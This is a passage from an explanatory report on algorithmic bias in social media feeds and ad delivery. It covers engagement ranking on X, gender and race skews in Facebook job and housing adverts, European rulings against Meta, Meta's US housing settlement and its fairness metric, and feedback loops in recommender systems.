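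The content of a feed also depends on who posts and who responds. Before Brady's team changed anything, 6% of posts on Bluesky were toxic and nearly a quarter were political. Almost nobody in the study interacted with the toxic posts. But a ranking that counts everybody's responses will promote a post that a small, very active group likes or argues about, even to people who would never have responded to it. Most users of an engagement-ranked feed may therefore be seeing posts that were promoted because of other people's engagement.

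Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one is meant to control for whom users choose to follow. If the algorithm influenced those choices, as it did in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the comparison misses that part of its effect. Milli and colleagues add that people may have learned to write the kind of post the algorithm rewards, and those posts appear in chronological feeds too. Both problems would make the long-run effect of engagement ranking look smaller than it is.

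The conservative tilt on X is harder to attribute to engagement. Gauthier and colleagues compared how often each kind of post appeared in the two feeds.

| | Conservative | Liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by activists | +2.8 points | +3.1 points |
| Posts by news outlets | −1.8 points | −4.8 points |
| All posts | +2.9 points | +1.0 point |

The algorithm promoted liberal and conservative activists by similar amounts. The gap between the sides comes largely from news outlets. The algorithm demoted them sharply, and liberal outlets lost more because they made up more of the chronological feed. News posts may rank low because few people respond to them, which would make the tilt a side effect of ranking for engagement. X may also have chosen to rank them lower for other reasons, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months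 by the time of the experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend on the owner's preferences. They also cite earlier research that found a right-wing tilt when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

### How X ranks posts in 2026

X has changed its ranking a good deal since these experiments. The April 2023 version that Milli and colleagues describe predicted ten kinds of engagement. In January 2026, X released code for a new system based on the design of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about 60 predictions for each post, including whether the user will copy its link, follow its author, or mute or block the author, and how many seconds the user will look at it. X still ranks posts by a weighted sum of these predictions.

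The weights X published on 13 August 2026 made copying a link worth 40 times as much as a like, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Someone who copies a link probably means to send it to a friend, which may be better evidence of the post's value than a like, though people also send each other posts that infuriate them.

Musk announced two more changes in October, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. The most detailed account of the weights after that comes from Peter Mick, an outsider who reads each code release with the help of an AI model. His thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from after 24 November, lists 0.708 points for a like, 20 for a share, and 20 for a reply between two people who follow each other. A predicted "not interested"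 response subtracts 55.72 points, up from 43.2 in August. At these weights, a 1.3% chance that the user will not be interested cancels out a like predicted with certainty.

X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies. A description in the code, which Mick quotes, says that for such posts "predicted replies are not counted" in the ranking. Suppose that a post asking people to reply has a 2% chance of a reply from a mutual follower, a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a "not interested" response:

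- Without the label: 0.40 + 0.07 − 0.28 = 0.19
- With the label: 0.07 − 0.28 = −0.21

Mick could not confirm that X had switched this rule on, because one setting is missing from the public code.

These changes address some of the faults that the experiments found. A "not interested" response is close to a stated preference, and the label removes a reward for one kind of manipulation. But penalizing uninteresting posts is not new. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that negative feedback already had a high weight in the formula Twitter released in 2023, within weeks of the study by Milli and colleagues. The penalty works only if the system predicts "not interested" responses well, and people may rarely press the button on a political post that annoys them but holds their attention.

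The public code also leaves the predictions largely unexplained. Germany's Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that the Grok model's role in ranking posts is unclear. Outsiders can see that X gives a share 20 points, but if the model overestimates how often people will share one side's posts, the list of weights will not show it.

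## Job adverts on Facebook: how cheap clicks decide who sees a vacancy

Facebook also uses predicted clicks to help decide who sees a job advert. The employer wants suitable people to apply. Facebook can't observe who is suitable, but it can find people who are likely to click on the advert and cheap to reach. Those people may be mostly men or mostly women, even if the employer asked for both.

In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) distinguish ad creation, in which the advertiser chooses an audience, from ad delivery, in which the platform chooses who in that audience sees the advert. Criticism of Facebook had focused on ad creation after reporters showed in 2016 that advertisers could exclude ethnic groups from seeing housing adverts. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on their own adverts to study ad delivery.

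### The auction

Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an advert, it runs an auction among the adverts whose audience includes that person. The winner is the advert with the highest "total value":

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability of that result, and the quality score reflects how interesting or useful Facebook expects people to find the advert. An advertiser can set a budget and let Facebook choose the bids.

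Such an auction can turn a small difference in click rates between groups into a large difference in how often they see an advert. Suppose an employer bids $1 a click for an advert that men have a 2.2% chance of clicking and women a 2.0% chance. Ignoring the quality score, the advert is worth $22 per 1,000 impressions among men and $20 among women. If the best rival advert is equally likely to be worth anything from $19.50 to $22.50, the employer's advert wins 83% of the auctions for men and 17% of those for women. If there are equally many auctions for each group, men see the advert five times as often as women, although they are only 10% more likely to click.

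A skew can also arise when men and women are equally likely to click. If both have a 2.0% chance of clicking, the advert is worth $20 per 1,000 impressions for either group. Suppose other advertisers pay more to reach women, so that the best rival advert is worth $15 to $21 for men and $18 to $24 for women. The vacancy then wins 83% of the auctions for men and 33% of those for women.

| Chance of a click (men, women) | Price of attention | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men's share of impressions |
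|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2%, 2.0% | Same for both | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| 2.0%, 2.0% | Higher for women | 83% | 33% | 71% |
| 2.0%, 2.1% | Higher for women | 83% | 50% | 63% |

In the last row, women are more likely to click, but men still see the advert more often. An employer who bid $1.20 would win every auction in all three rows, so in this example the skew affects only employers who bid too little to outbid the competition.

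### When women cost more to reach

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found a real example similar to the last row. They ran an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries, without targeting either sex. Facebook showed it to more men than women, although women had a consistently higher click-through rate. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that other advertisers had bid up the price of reaching younger women because they were a prized audience. A system that tries to get the most from a budget will then favour men.

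Better click predictions would not have corrected this. Facebook may have predicted quite accurately that women would click more, but the price of reaching them still outweighed their higher predicted click rate.

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same advert at daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The share of men among the people it reached fell from more than 55% at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at the highest. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the audience was all adult US users, and −0.73 in smaller audiences built from random phone numbers. The experiment did not record what rival advertisers were paying, but only the budget varied, and men's or women's interest in an advert is unlikely to depend on a budget they couldn't see.

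A small charity and a large company could therefore place the same vacancy, choose the same audience and reach a different mix of people.

### What Facebook inferred from a picture

To study the effect of an advert's content, Ali and colleagues ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and the same kind of target audience. The audience reached by a bodybuilding advert was on average more than 75% men, while a cosmetics advert's was more than 90% women.

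They then reduced both adverts to a link and a blank picture and put the parts back one at a time. With only the link and blank picture, men made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding advert and 40% for the cosmetics advert. Restoring the text or headline made little difference, but restoring the picture changed the share of men to 91% for bodybuilding and 5% for cosmetics. When the researchers mixed the two adverts, cosmetics text with a bodybuilding picture reached men and women about equally, while bodybuilding text with a cosmetics picture still went mainly to women.

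The skew was there from the start of each run, so people's reactions to these adverts do not seem to have caused it. In another test, Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women in the audience had reversed, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

Ali and colleagues ran adverts with five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, all made 98% transparent. Viewers saw white squares, but the files still contained the pictures. When the adverts were aimed at all US users, men made up about 58% of the audience for those with masculine pictures and about 44% for those with feminine pictures. In the smaller audiences the figures were 43% and 39%, a narrower but still statistically significant gap. Visible versions of the pictures gave much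 the same results.

Viewers could not tell these adverts apart, so the difference must have come from software that classified the images and estimated who would find them relevant. For technical reasons, the researchers had set these adverts to reach as many people as possible rather than to get clicks. Facebook's predictions therefore seem to have influenced delivery even when the advertiser had not asked for clicks.

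### Lumberjacks, cashiers and taxi drivers

Ali and colleagues next advertised 11 kinds of job, linking each advert to real vacancies. They ran five versions of each, with a picture of a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people, so the result for a job would not depend on a single picture. They chose clicks as the objective for all the adverts and ran them for 24 hours with the same audience and bidding strategy.

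In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job adverts was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver adverts was 75% Black. The audience for janitor adverts was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black.

The higher price of showing adverts to women cannot explain these differences, because every advert faced the same competition for the same people. A general difference in how much men and women use Facebook cannot explain them either, because it would affect all 11 jobs alike. Ali and colleagues therefore treat only a difference between adverts as evidence of skew, and do not assume that an unskewed advert would reach equal numbers of each group.

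The figures on race are less reliable than those on sex. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which do. They built an audience from about 900,000 white voters in one set of regions and a similar number of Black voters in another, then inferred viewers' race from the locations Facebook reported. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber jobs than people around Charlotte, whatever their race, that would look like a racial skew. In a separate test of housing adverts, they removed this problem by also running each advert with the two groups' regions swapped, but they did not do this for the job adverts.

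They also warn that their results may not hold for every lumber advert, since another employer would use different words and pictures.

### Separating skew from qualifications

The lumber result could have an innocent explanation. More men than women may have experience of forestry, and US law lets employers aim adverts at people with the right qualifications. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann designed their 2021 audit, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, to test this explanation.

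The researchers advertised pairs of similar jobs at companies that employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery work for the pizza chain Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for the grocery service Instacart, where women are much more common. Someone qualified to deliver pizzas is also qualified to deliver groceries, so any difference in qualifications between men and women should affect both adverts equally.

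Suppose 40% of the qualified people in the audience are women. A system that selected people only by qualification would show each advert to a group that was about 40% women. If the Domino's advert reached 30% women and the Instacart advert 45%, qualifications would not explain the 15-point gap. The researchers do not need to know the 40% figure to compare the two adverts, because it is the same for both.

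Imana and colleagues found a gender skew in the delivery of job adverts on Facebook that differences in qualifications could not justify, but they did not find one on LinkedIn. Skewed delivery may therefore be avoidable, although failing to detect a skew is weaker evidence than detecting one.

The method rules out the defence that Facebook was merely finding the people best able to do each job, but does not identify what caused the skew on Facebook. The system may have learned from earlier clicks on each company's adverts, or women may have been keener to work for Instacart for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

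### The Dutch and French decisions

Campaigners ran simpler tests of the same kind and took the results to European regulators. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies on Facebook in the UK. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics and 75% for pilots. Women made up 95% of the people who saw the advert for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists.

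The group then ran job adverts in six countries, including France and the Netherlands. According to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the group targeted all adults who lived in a country or had recently been there, and asked Facebook to find those most likely to click. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, overall, men made up 90.9% of viewers for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of viewers for receptionist jobs, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that took the complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

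On 18 February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta Ireland, which manages Facebook's adverts in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of gender. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, so the ruling did not require proof that Meta intended to favour either sex.

According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary of the ruling, showing job adverts is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, and the tests by Global Witness were enough to establish a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to refute that presumption, and the institute found that it had not. In the CNN report *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Dotto quotes the institute as saying that Meta had acknowledged that gender "can be part of the algorithm". Meta had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping.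 The institute held that the company must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps to neutralise it.

France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) describes tests by campaign groups in which women made up 94% of the viewers of an advert for a childcare job and men 85% of the viewers of an advert for a pilot. Based on these results and existing research on discrimination by algorithms, the authority presumed indirect discrimination against both sexes. Each sex missed openings in jobs mostly done by the other, and women lost more if the jobs they missed were better paid. The authority gave the platform three months to make sure its job adverts did not discriminate.

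Global Witness did not pair jobs with equal qualifications or vary its budget, so its figures cannot separate the effects of price, predicted interest and suitability as the academic audits did. Price does not seem to have been the main cause of the disparity, however. If it had been, because women cost more to reach, every advert would have skewed towards men, but the nursery and receptionist adverts went almost entirely to women. The two regulators did not need to establish the cause, because a large enough disparity shifted the burden of proof to the company that holds the data.

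Meta said little publicly about either decision and would not comment on the Dutch one. In 2023 it had told Global Witness that it did not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender, and that it was working with outside experts on algorithmic fairness. That ban applies when advertisers create adverts, but the complaint was about how adverts are delivered, and Global Witness had not targeted either sex. Ali and colleagues had warned that restricting targeting could make delivery matter more, because advertisers who cannot narrow their audiences leave more of the selection to the platform.

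Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the French decision on 4 November and said it was assessing its options. To settle a US lawsuit, Meta had already agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts there, but that agreement did not cover job adverts in Europe.

Neither decision is legally binding. Experts told Dotto that a Dutch court would have to consider the institute's findings if the case went further. The French authority can order an organisation to act on its recommendations and, if that fails, publish a special report naming the organisation. The three-month deadline it gave the platform passed around January 2026. Its annual report in April described the case without naming Facebook and did not mention a reply from the company or an order to comply.

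### Does delivery only reflect people's interests?

A Facebook spokesperson told Global Witness in 2021 that the system tries to show people the adverts "they will be most interested in". This is a reasonable defence for some adverts. Ali and colleagues also advertised lists of the year's best albums. White users made up 45% of the audience for a general list, 80% for country music and 13% for hip-hop, and the researchers accept that the system may be working as intended here. Men may likewise be more interested than women in working as mechanics. If so, an employer who pays for clicks would get fewer from an evenly mixed audience.

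Interest does not explain why fewer women than men saw Lambrecht and Tucker's advert, since women who saw it were more likely to click. Interest could explain the results of the other audits if Facebook accurately predicts how people would respond to the adverts.

The hidden pictures show that Facebook predicted a difference between men and women before anyone could have reacted to those images. The prediction could still be correct, since it may rest on how millions of people responded to similar pictures. But if Facebook rarely showed women an advert for mechanics, it would collect few of their responses and be slow to discover a mistaken prediction.

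Click-through rates stayed steady after Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures, but the few women who saw the bodybuilding picture may have been those Facebook expected to like it. If so, their clicks are weak evidence of the interests of women in general.

Even accurate predictions don't justify the size of the skews. If Facebook had equal numbers of male and female users and showed adverts in proportion to each group's interest, men would have to be 24 times as likely as women to click on the UK advert for a mechanic's job to make up 96% of its audience. An auction can produce the same result from a much smaller difference. In the invented example, men were 10% more likely to click and saw the advert five times as often.

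Facebook could measure the real differences by showing some vacancies to a random sample of the audience and comparing how often men and women click. Ali and colleagues suggest such random delivery as a possible remedy for some adverts. Outsiders cannot easily run this test because an advertiser cannot switch off the platform's choice of viewers.

The test would still measure clicks, while the employer wants good applicants. A woman who would make an excellent mechanic gains nothing from an accurate forecast that most women will ignore the vacancy. She is also unlikely to learn that she missed it. Ali and colleagues point out that someone curious about adverts aimed at other people can buy a different newspaper or watch a different programme, but has no similar way to see the adverts Facebook shows them.

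Removing click prediction would not guarantee that job adverts reach different groups evenly. The budget experiment suggests that a vacancy with a small budget could still lose the auctions for whichever group other advertisers pay more to reach. Ali and colleagues therefore also suggest moving job adverts out of the ordinary auction and into listings that people search, or requiring the delivery system to meet a chosen standard of fairness.

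## Housing adverts on Meta: a single fairness score and its gaps

In January 2023 Meta became subject to a numerical fairness standard for housing adverts in the United States under a settlement with the Justice Department. The standard applies to each advert's "variance", which measures how far the mix of people who see the advert differs from the mix of people eligible to see it. This score is also a proxy for the goal, which is that people have an equal chance of learning about a home whatever their sex or race. A platform can improve the score without improving anyone's chance.

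### The settlement

The case began in 2018, when the US housing department filed a complaint alleging that Facebook had broken the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, including in adverts, by race, sex, religion, disability and other characteristics. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and settled the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, calls the case the first in which the federal government challenged algorithmic bias under that law. The Justice Department objected to targeting options that let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics, to a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to ad delivery itself.

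In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but accepted a civil penalty of $115,054. It agreed to withdraw the lookalike tool for housing adverts and to build a Variance Reduction System, which would make the audience that saw each advert more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, which extended the settlement to four years.

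### How Meta calculates variance

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each group, such as women, Meta compares two shares:

eligible ratio = adverts of all kinds shown to the group's eligible members in the past 30 days ÷ adverts of all kinds shown to the whole eligible audience

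delivery ratio = this advert's impressions among the group ÷ all of this advert's impressions

It then adds up the gaps between the two shares across all groups and halves the total:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Meta calculates this once for men and women, and again for African American, Hispanic, white and other users.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible to see an advert for a flat. In the past month each woman saw 60 adverts and each man 40, so the eligible ratio is 60% women to 40% men. The advert gets 2,000 impressions, of which 900 (45%) go to women and 1,100 (55%) to men. Its variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, or 15%. To match the eligible ratio, Meta would have to move 300 impressions (15% of the total) from men to women.

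Women make up half of the eligible people in this example but should get 60% of the impressions, because they see more adverts in general. This is reasonable if they see more adverts only because they spend more time on the site.

The targets set the percentage of housing adverts in each four-month period that must have a variance of at most 10% or at most 5%. Meta does not have to bring every advert under these limits.

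| Limit on variance | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The targets started about ten percentage points lower, and the Justice Department required Meta to reach these final targets by the end of 2023. The advert for the flat, with a variance of 15%, would miss both limits for sex. Meta could still comply if few enough other adverts missed them too.

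### Changing bids without seeing anyone's race or sex

The system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number above or below one in the auction that decides which advert a person sees. While an advert is running, Meta periodically counts its impressions by group. It takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and postcode. It adds random noise to the counts before using them, to stop anyone working out an individual's estimated race.

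When the advert next has a chance to appear, a machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid. The model receives the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the potential viewer. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race. It has learned from past adverts which adjustment is likely to reduce variance for viewers with similar embeddings. This can work only if the embeddings contain traces of sex and race, so the model indirectly uses information about both.

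To illustrate the adjustment, suppose a housing advert faces the same competition as the invented job advert, which lost more auctions for women because other advertisers paid more to reach them. Suppose also that the eligible ratio is 50% and the model distinguishes men from women perfectly.

| Adjustment | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 33% | 21% |
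| Bid for women × 1.15 | 83% | 83% | 0% |
| Bid for men × 0.85 | 33% | 33% | 0% |

Raising the bid for women and lowering the bid for men both give a perfect fairness score. Raising the bid for women lets many more women see the advert, at a higher cost to the advertiser. Lowering the bid for men reduces the number of men who see it without increasing the number of women who do.

### What the terms permit

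"Levelling down" means reducing one group's exposure to match another group's, without helping the second group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the settlement permits this because no target prevents total impressions from falling.

The terms also base variance on impressions rather than people. If Meta shows an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets 100 impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50%, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman saw the advert. This example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that Meta meets its targets this way. Calculating variance from reach, the number of different people who see an advert, would fix this.

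Another gap is that the targets count every advert equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta may leave 19% of adverts with more than 1,000 impressions above the 10% limit for race, and the terms do not stop it from choosing the largest ones. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used a sample of 32,867 US political adverts from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of those impressions. Under the 5% limit for race, Meta may exempt 39% of adverts, and the largest 39% in the sample accounted for 90.3% of impressions.

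These figures are also hypothetical, and they assume that spending on housing adverts is as concentrated as spending on political ones. The Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing adverts, and there is no evidence that Meta exempts the large ones. In Meta's reported results, adverts with more than 1,000 impressions meet the limits slightly more often than the wider group that starts at 300, whereas favouring small adverts would produce the opposite pattern. However, a campaign with 1,000 impressions is small, so these results do not rule out worse performance among the very largest adverts. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for different sizes of advert.

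The system also does not protect people from discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, according to *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn based on the same research. Suppose the eligible audience is divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and an advert's impressions are split equally between Black men and white women. Each sex and each race receives half the impressions, so both variances are zero, but no Black woman sees the advert.

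### The paired experiments

To find out what the system does in practice, Imana and colleagues ran each advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing adverts, so the researchers instead used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with 7,500 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They repeated each test on three audiences, separately for race and sex, which made 36 pairs. The two copies in a pair went to different people so that they would not compete with each other, but this meant they may have faced different competition from other advertisers.

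The system reduced racial variance, as intended under the settlement. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. The tests are less informative about sex, because variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of adverts with the system switched on. This method is partly circular because it assumes that the system hits its target on average. But the estimate of 42% Black users is very close to the 43% the researchers calculated separately from the number of people on their lists whom Meta could match to accounts. The circularity therefore probably did not create the result.

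The system also reduced the adverts' mean reach by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02% on average. A landlord whose advert would otherwise reach 1,000 people could expect to reach about 900 for the same money.

Some loss of reach might be acceptable if it makes the audience fairer, but it is harder to justify when the group that was missing out gains nothing. Imana and colleagues often found this with the hair product advert, which they had chosen because they expected it to go mainly to Black women. In four of the six pairs, both groups saw less of the advert when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other.

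The terms permit levelling down, and the researchers also observed it. The evidence is limited to six comparisons of one advert unrelated to housing, so it does not show how often this happens with housing adverts.

### Job and credit adverts

Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit adverts. For all three kinds of advert, its stated aim was to make the audience more closely reflect the people eligible to see the advert (Meta, 2023). But Meta had no legally binding targets for job or credit adverts.

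Imana and colleagues tested this by running the hair product advert with each label on three audiences. When the advert was labelled as housing, the audience that saw it was 43% to 44% Black. That share was 55% to 60% when the advert was labelled as employment or credit, close to the 60% to 65% it had with no label. Variance stayed above 10% under both voluntary labels.

One advert cannot show how the system treats job adverts in general, but the result suggests that extending the system to jobs did not solve the problem that earlier audits of job adverts had found. It also supports binding targets, because the advert came within the limit only under the label for which Meta was legally required to meet it.

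### Splitting the budget

In another set of 36 comparisons, Imana and colleagues found that an advertiser can make its audience fairer without reducing reach. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system.

Splitting the budget reached more Black users, white users, women and men in the great majority of comparisons. It also cost less per person reached. The method is easier for advertisers to understand because each group's share of the budget is fixed in advance, whereas Meta does not tell advertisers how its system has changed their bids.

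However, equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 among women and $8 among men, spending $10 on each group buys 1,000 impressions among women and 1,250 among men. Imana and colleagues report the reach and cost of the split campaigns but not their variance, so the experiment does not show whether this method would meet the settlement's targets. They present the method as evidence that Meta could do better, but do not claim it is the final answer.

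Landlords could not easily split their budgets this way themselves. The settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that describe people's race or sex, and most landlords do not have lists like the ones the researchers built from voter records. Meta could split the budget for them, using the race estimates it already uses to calculate variance. Dividing a small budget among many combinations of characteristics would still be difficult.

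Imana and colleagues also suggest forbidding the system from reducing an advert's total impressions, or changing Meta's pricing so that Meta shares the cost with advertisers.

### What the reviewer checked

The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse and pays its fees, and the Justice Department approved the choice. Guidehouse found in its first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), that Meta had met the lower initial targets. Meta also met the final targets when they took effect, though narrowly for race. Guidehouse reported in March 2024 that, between September and December 2023, 81.3% of adverts with at least 300 impressions were within the 10% limit, against a target of 80.1%.

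The margins later widened. For May to August 2024, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives 83.8% for the same measure and confirms that Meta exceeded all eight targets.

Guidehouse recalculated these percentages from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. That rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic but not in the totals, so Guidehouse also created artificial data to test how Meta estimates race and adds noise. With these data, the noise raised average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and lowered the share of adverts within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. The noise therefore made it harder on average for Meta to comply, and it also made the score unreliable for individual adverts. One artificial advert's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 calculations from the same impressions.

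The reviews found that Meta's software had sometimes sampled too few eligible users. In 2024 Guidehouse also discovered that Meta had left some housing adverts out of the calculation because advertisers had given them a second label, such as employment. Meta still met its targets after Guidehouse allowed for these faults.

Guidehouse's checks could not reveal the loss of reach that Imana and colleagues found, because Guidehouse received no information about what advertisers paid and did not run test adverts. Both its reports and the paired experiments show that the system reduces variance, but only the experiments show that it also reduces reach.

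### The case for a limit that a court can enforce

Despite its gaps, the settlement placed Meta's ad delivery under court oversight for the first time. When the Justice Department announced it in June 2022, it warned that it would go ahead with the lawsuit if Meta did not change its system enough. Once the targets were in place, the government could start a formal dispute if Meta missed them for two consecutive periods. If at least 60 days of talks failed, the government could ask the court for any remedy the law allows. The Dutch and French authorities that later ruled on job adverts had no comparable power to enforce a numerical target.

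The limits are also strict enough to rule out very skewed audiences for most adverts. If the eligible ratio is 50%, an advert whose audience is 85% women has a variance of 35%, and Meta would have to cut the share of women to 60% or less to meet the 10% limit. A better score could have required Meta to reach more people in the group that was missing out, but the government could still use this one to detect a large skew without having to prove what caused it or whether anyone intended it.

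### After June 2026

The settlement was due to run until 27 June 2026, and the court kept its authority over the case only until then. It is unclear whether the two sides extended the settlement or whether Meta has kept the system running since. In November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the court docket showed no filings after January 2023. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the last covering the period to August 2024.

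ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only minor edits to Meta's help page on housing, employment and financial adverts between 28 June and 1 August 2026. This suggests that Meta did not immediately drop the labels, but the housing label may no longer change who sees an advert.

Even if the settlement has ended, the Fair Housing Act still applies. The government gave up only the claims it had when the settlement took effect in 2022, and it promised not to sue over the original allegations only while the settlement lasted. It therefore appears free to bring a new case if Meta goes back to its old way of delivering housing adverts. Without agreed percentage targets, it would have to prove unlawful discrimination in court, which is much harder than showing that Meta had missed a target.

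## Recommenders trained on the behaviour they produce

Facebook could be slow to notice that it had misjudged women's interest in a mechanic's job. Any recommender that learns from its own logs can be similarly slow to correct errors about items it rarely shows, even if there is no auction and clicks measure the goal perfectly.

### How the loop works

People can click only on what a recommender shows them. Engineers retrain the recommender on the logged clicks, and the retrained version chooses what people see next.

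Suppose a music service has two new songs, and 5% of listeners would play each one if offered it. The service offers each song to 20 people. Song A happens to get two plays and song B gets none, as a song like this will 36% of the time. The service now estimates that 10% of listeners would play A and 0% would play B, so it offers only A. After another thousand offers, its estimate for A has fallen to about 5%, which is correct. Its estimate for B is still 0%, because it has not offered B again.

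The loop corrects estimates that are too high and preserves estimates that are too low. (Real services judge a new song partly by its similarity to older ones, so they rarely start from zero, but a guess that is too low can persist in the same way.)

The loop also affects A/B tests. If 5% of users get a new model, the other 95% still produce most of the data that trains both models, so the new one learns mainly from responses to the old model's recommendations. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes cases from the games platform Roblox. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive one afterwards, and several ranking changes did better after launch than in their tests. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes. Creators may also have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, so training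 data may not fully explain the thumbnail result.

### Position, exposure and popularity bias

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) lists several biases in records of user behaviour. The three that matter most here arise at different points in the feedback loop.

Position bias, the extra attention people give to the top of a list, affects how they respond to the items they see. Exposure bias arises because the log holds no responses to items they didn't see. Popularity bias appears in the recommendations themselves. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) defines it as recommending popular items more often than their popularity warrants. A bookshop's recommender would show this bias if a thriller accounted for 10% of sales but filled 40% of recommendations.

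Position bias can produce popularity bias. A thriller in first place gets extra clicks because of its position. The model is then retrained on those clicks as if they showed appeal, so the thriller stays first and its sales pull further ahead. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) reports experiments on an e-commerce platform in which correcting for position bias distributed visibility and interactions more evenly across products, without hurting engagement or financial results.

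### A simulated community

Studying the loop in isolation requires knowing what people really want, which logs don't record. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) therefore simulated 100 users and set the users' preferences themselves. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user picked one item they had not already chosen. The researchers averaged their results over ten such communities.

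Users in the simulation know most of an item's value to them in advance, but they discount items further down the list, multiplying the apparent value of the item in place n by n^(−0.8). The tenth item counts for 16% as much as it would in first place, so a user prefers it to the first item only if it looks more than six times as good. The recommender influences users only through the order of the list.

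Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders with two benchmarks. The four ranked items by overall popularity, by item attributes, by what a user's social connections had chosen, or by matrix factorisation, which describes users and items with a small set of numbers inferred from past choices. One benchmark ranked items at random, and the other, the "ideal" recommender, ranked them by each user's true preferences.

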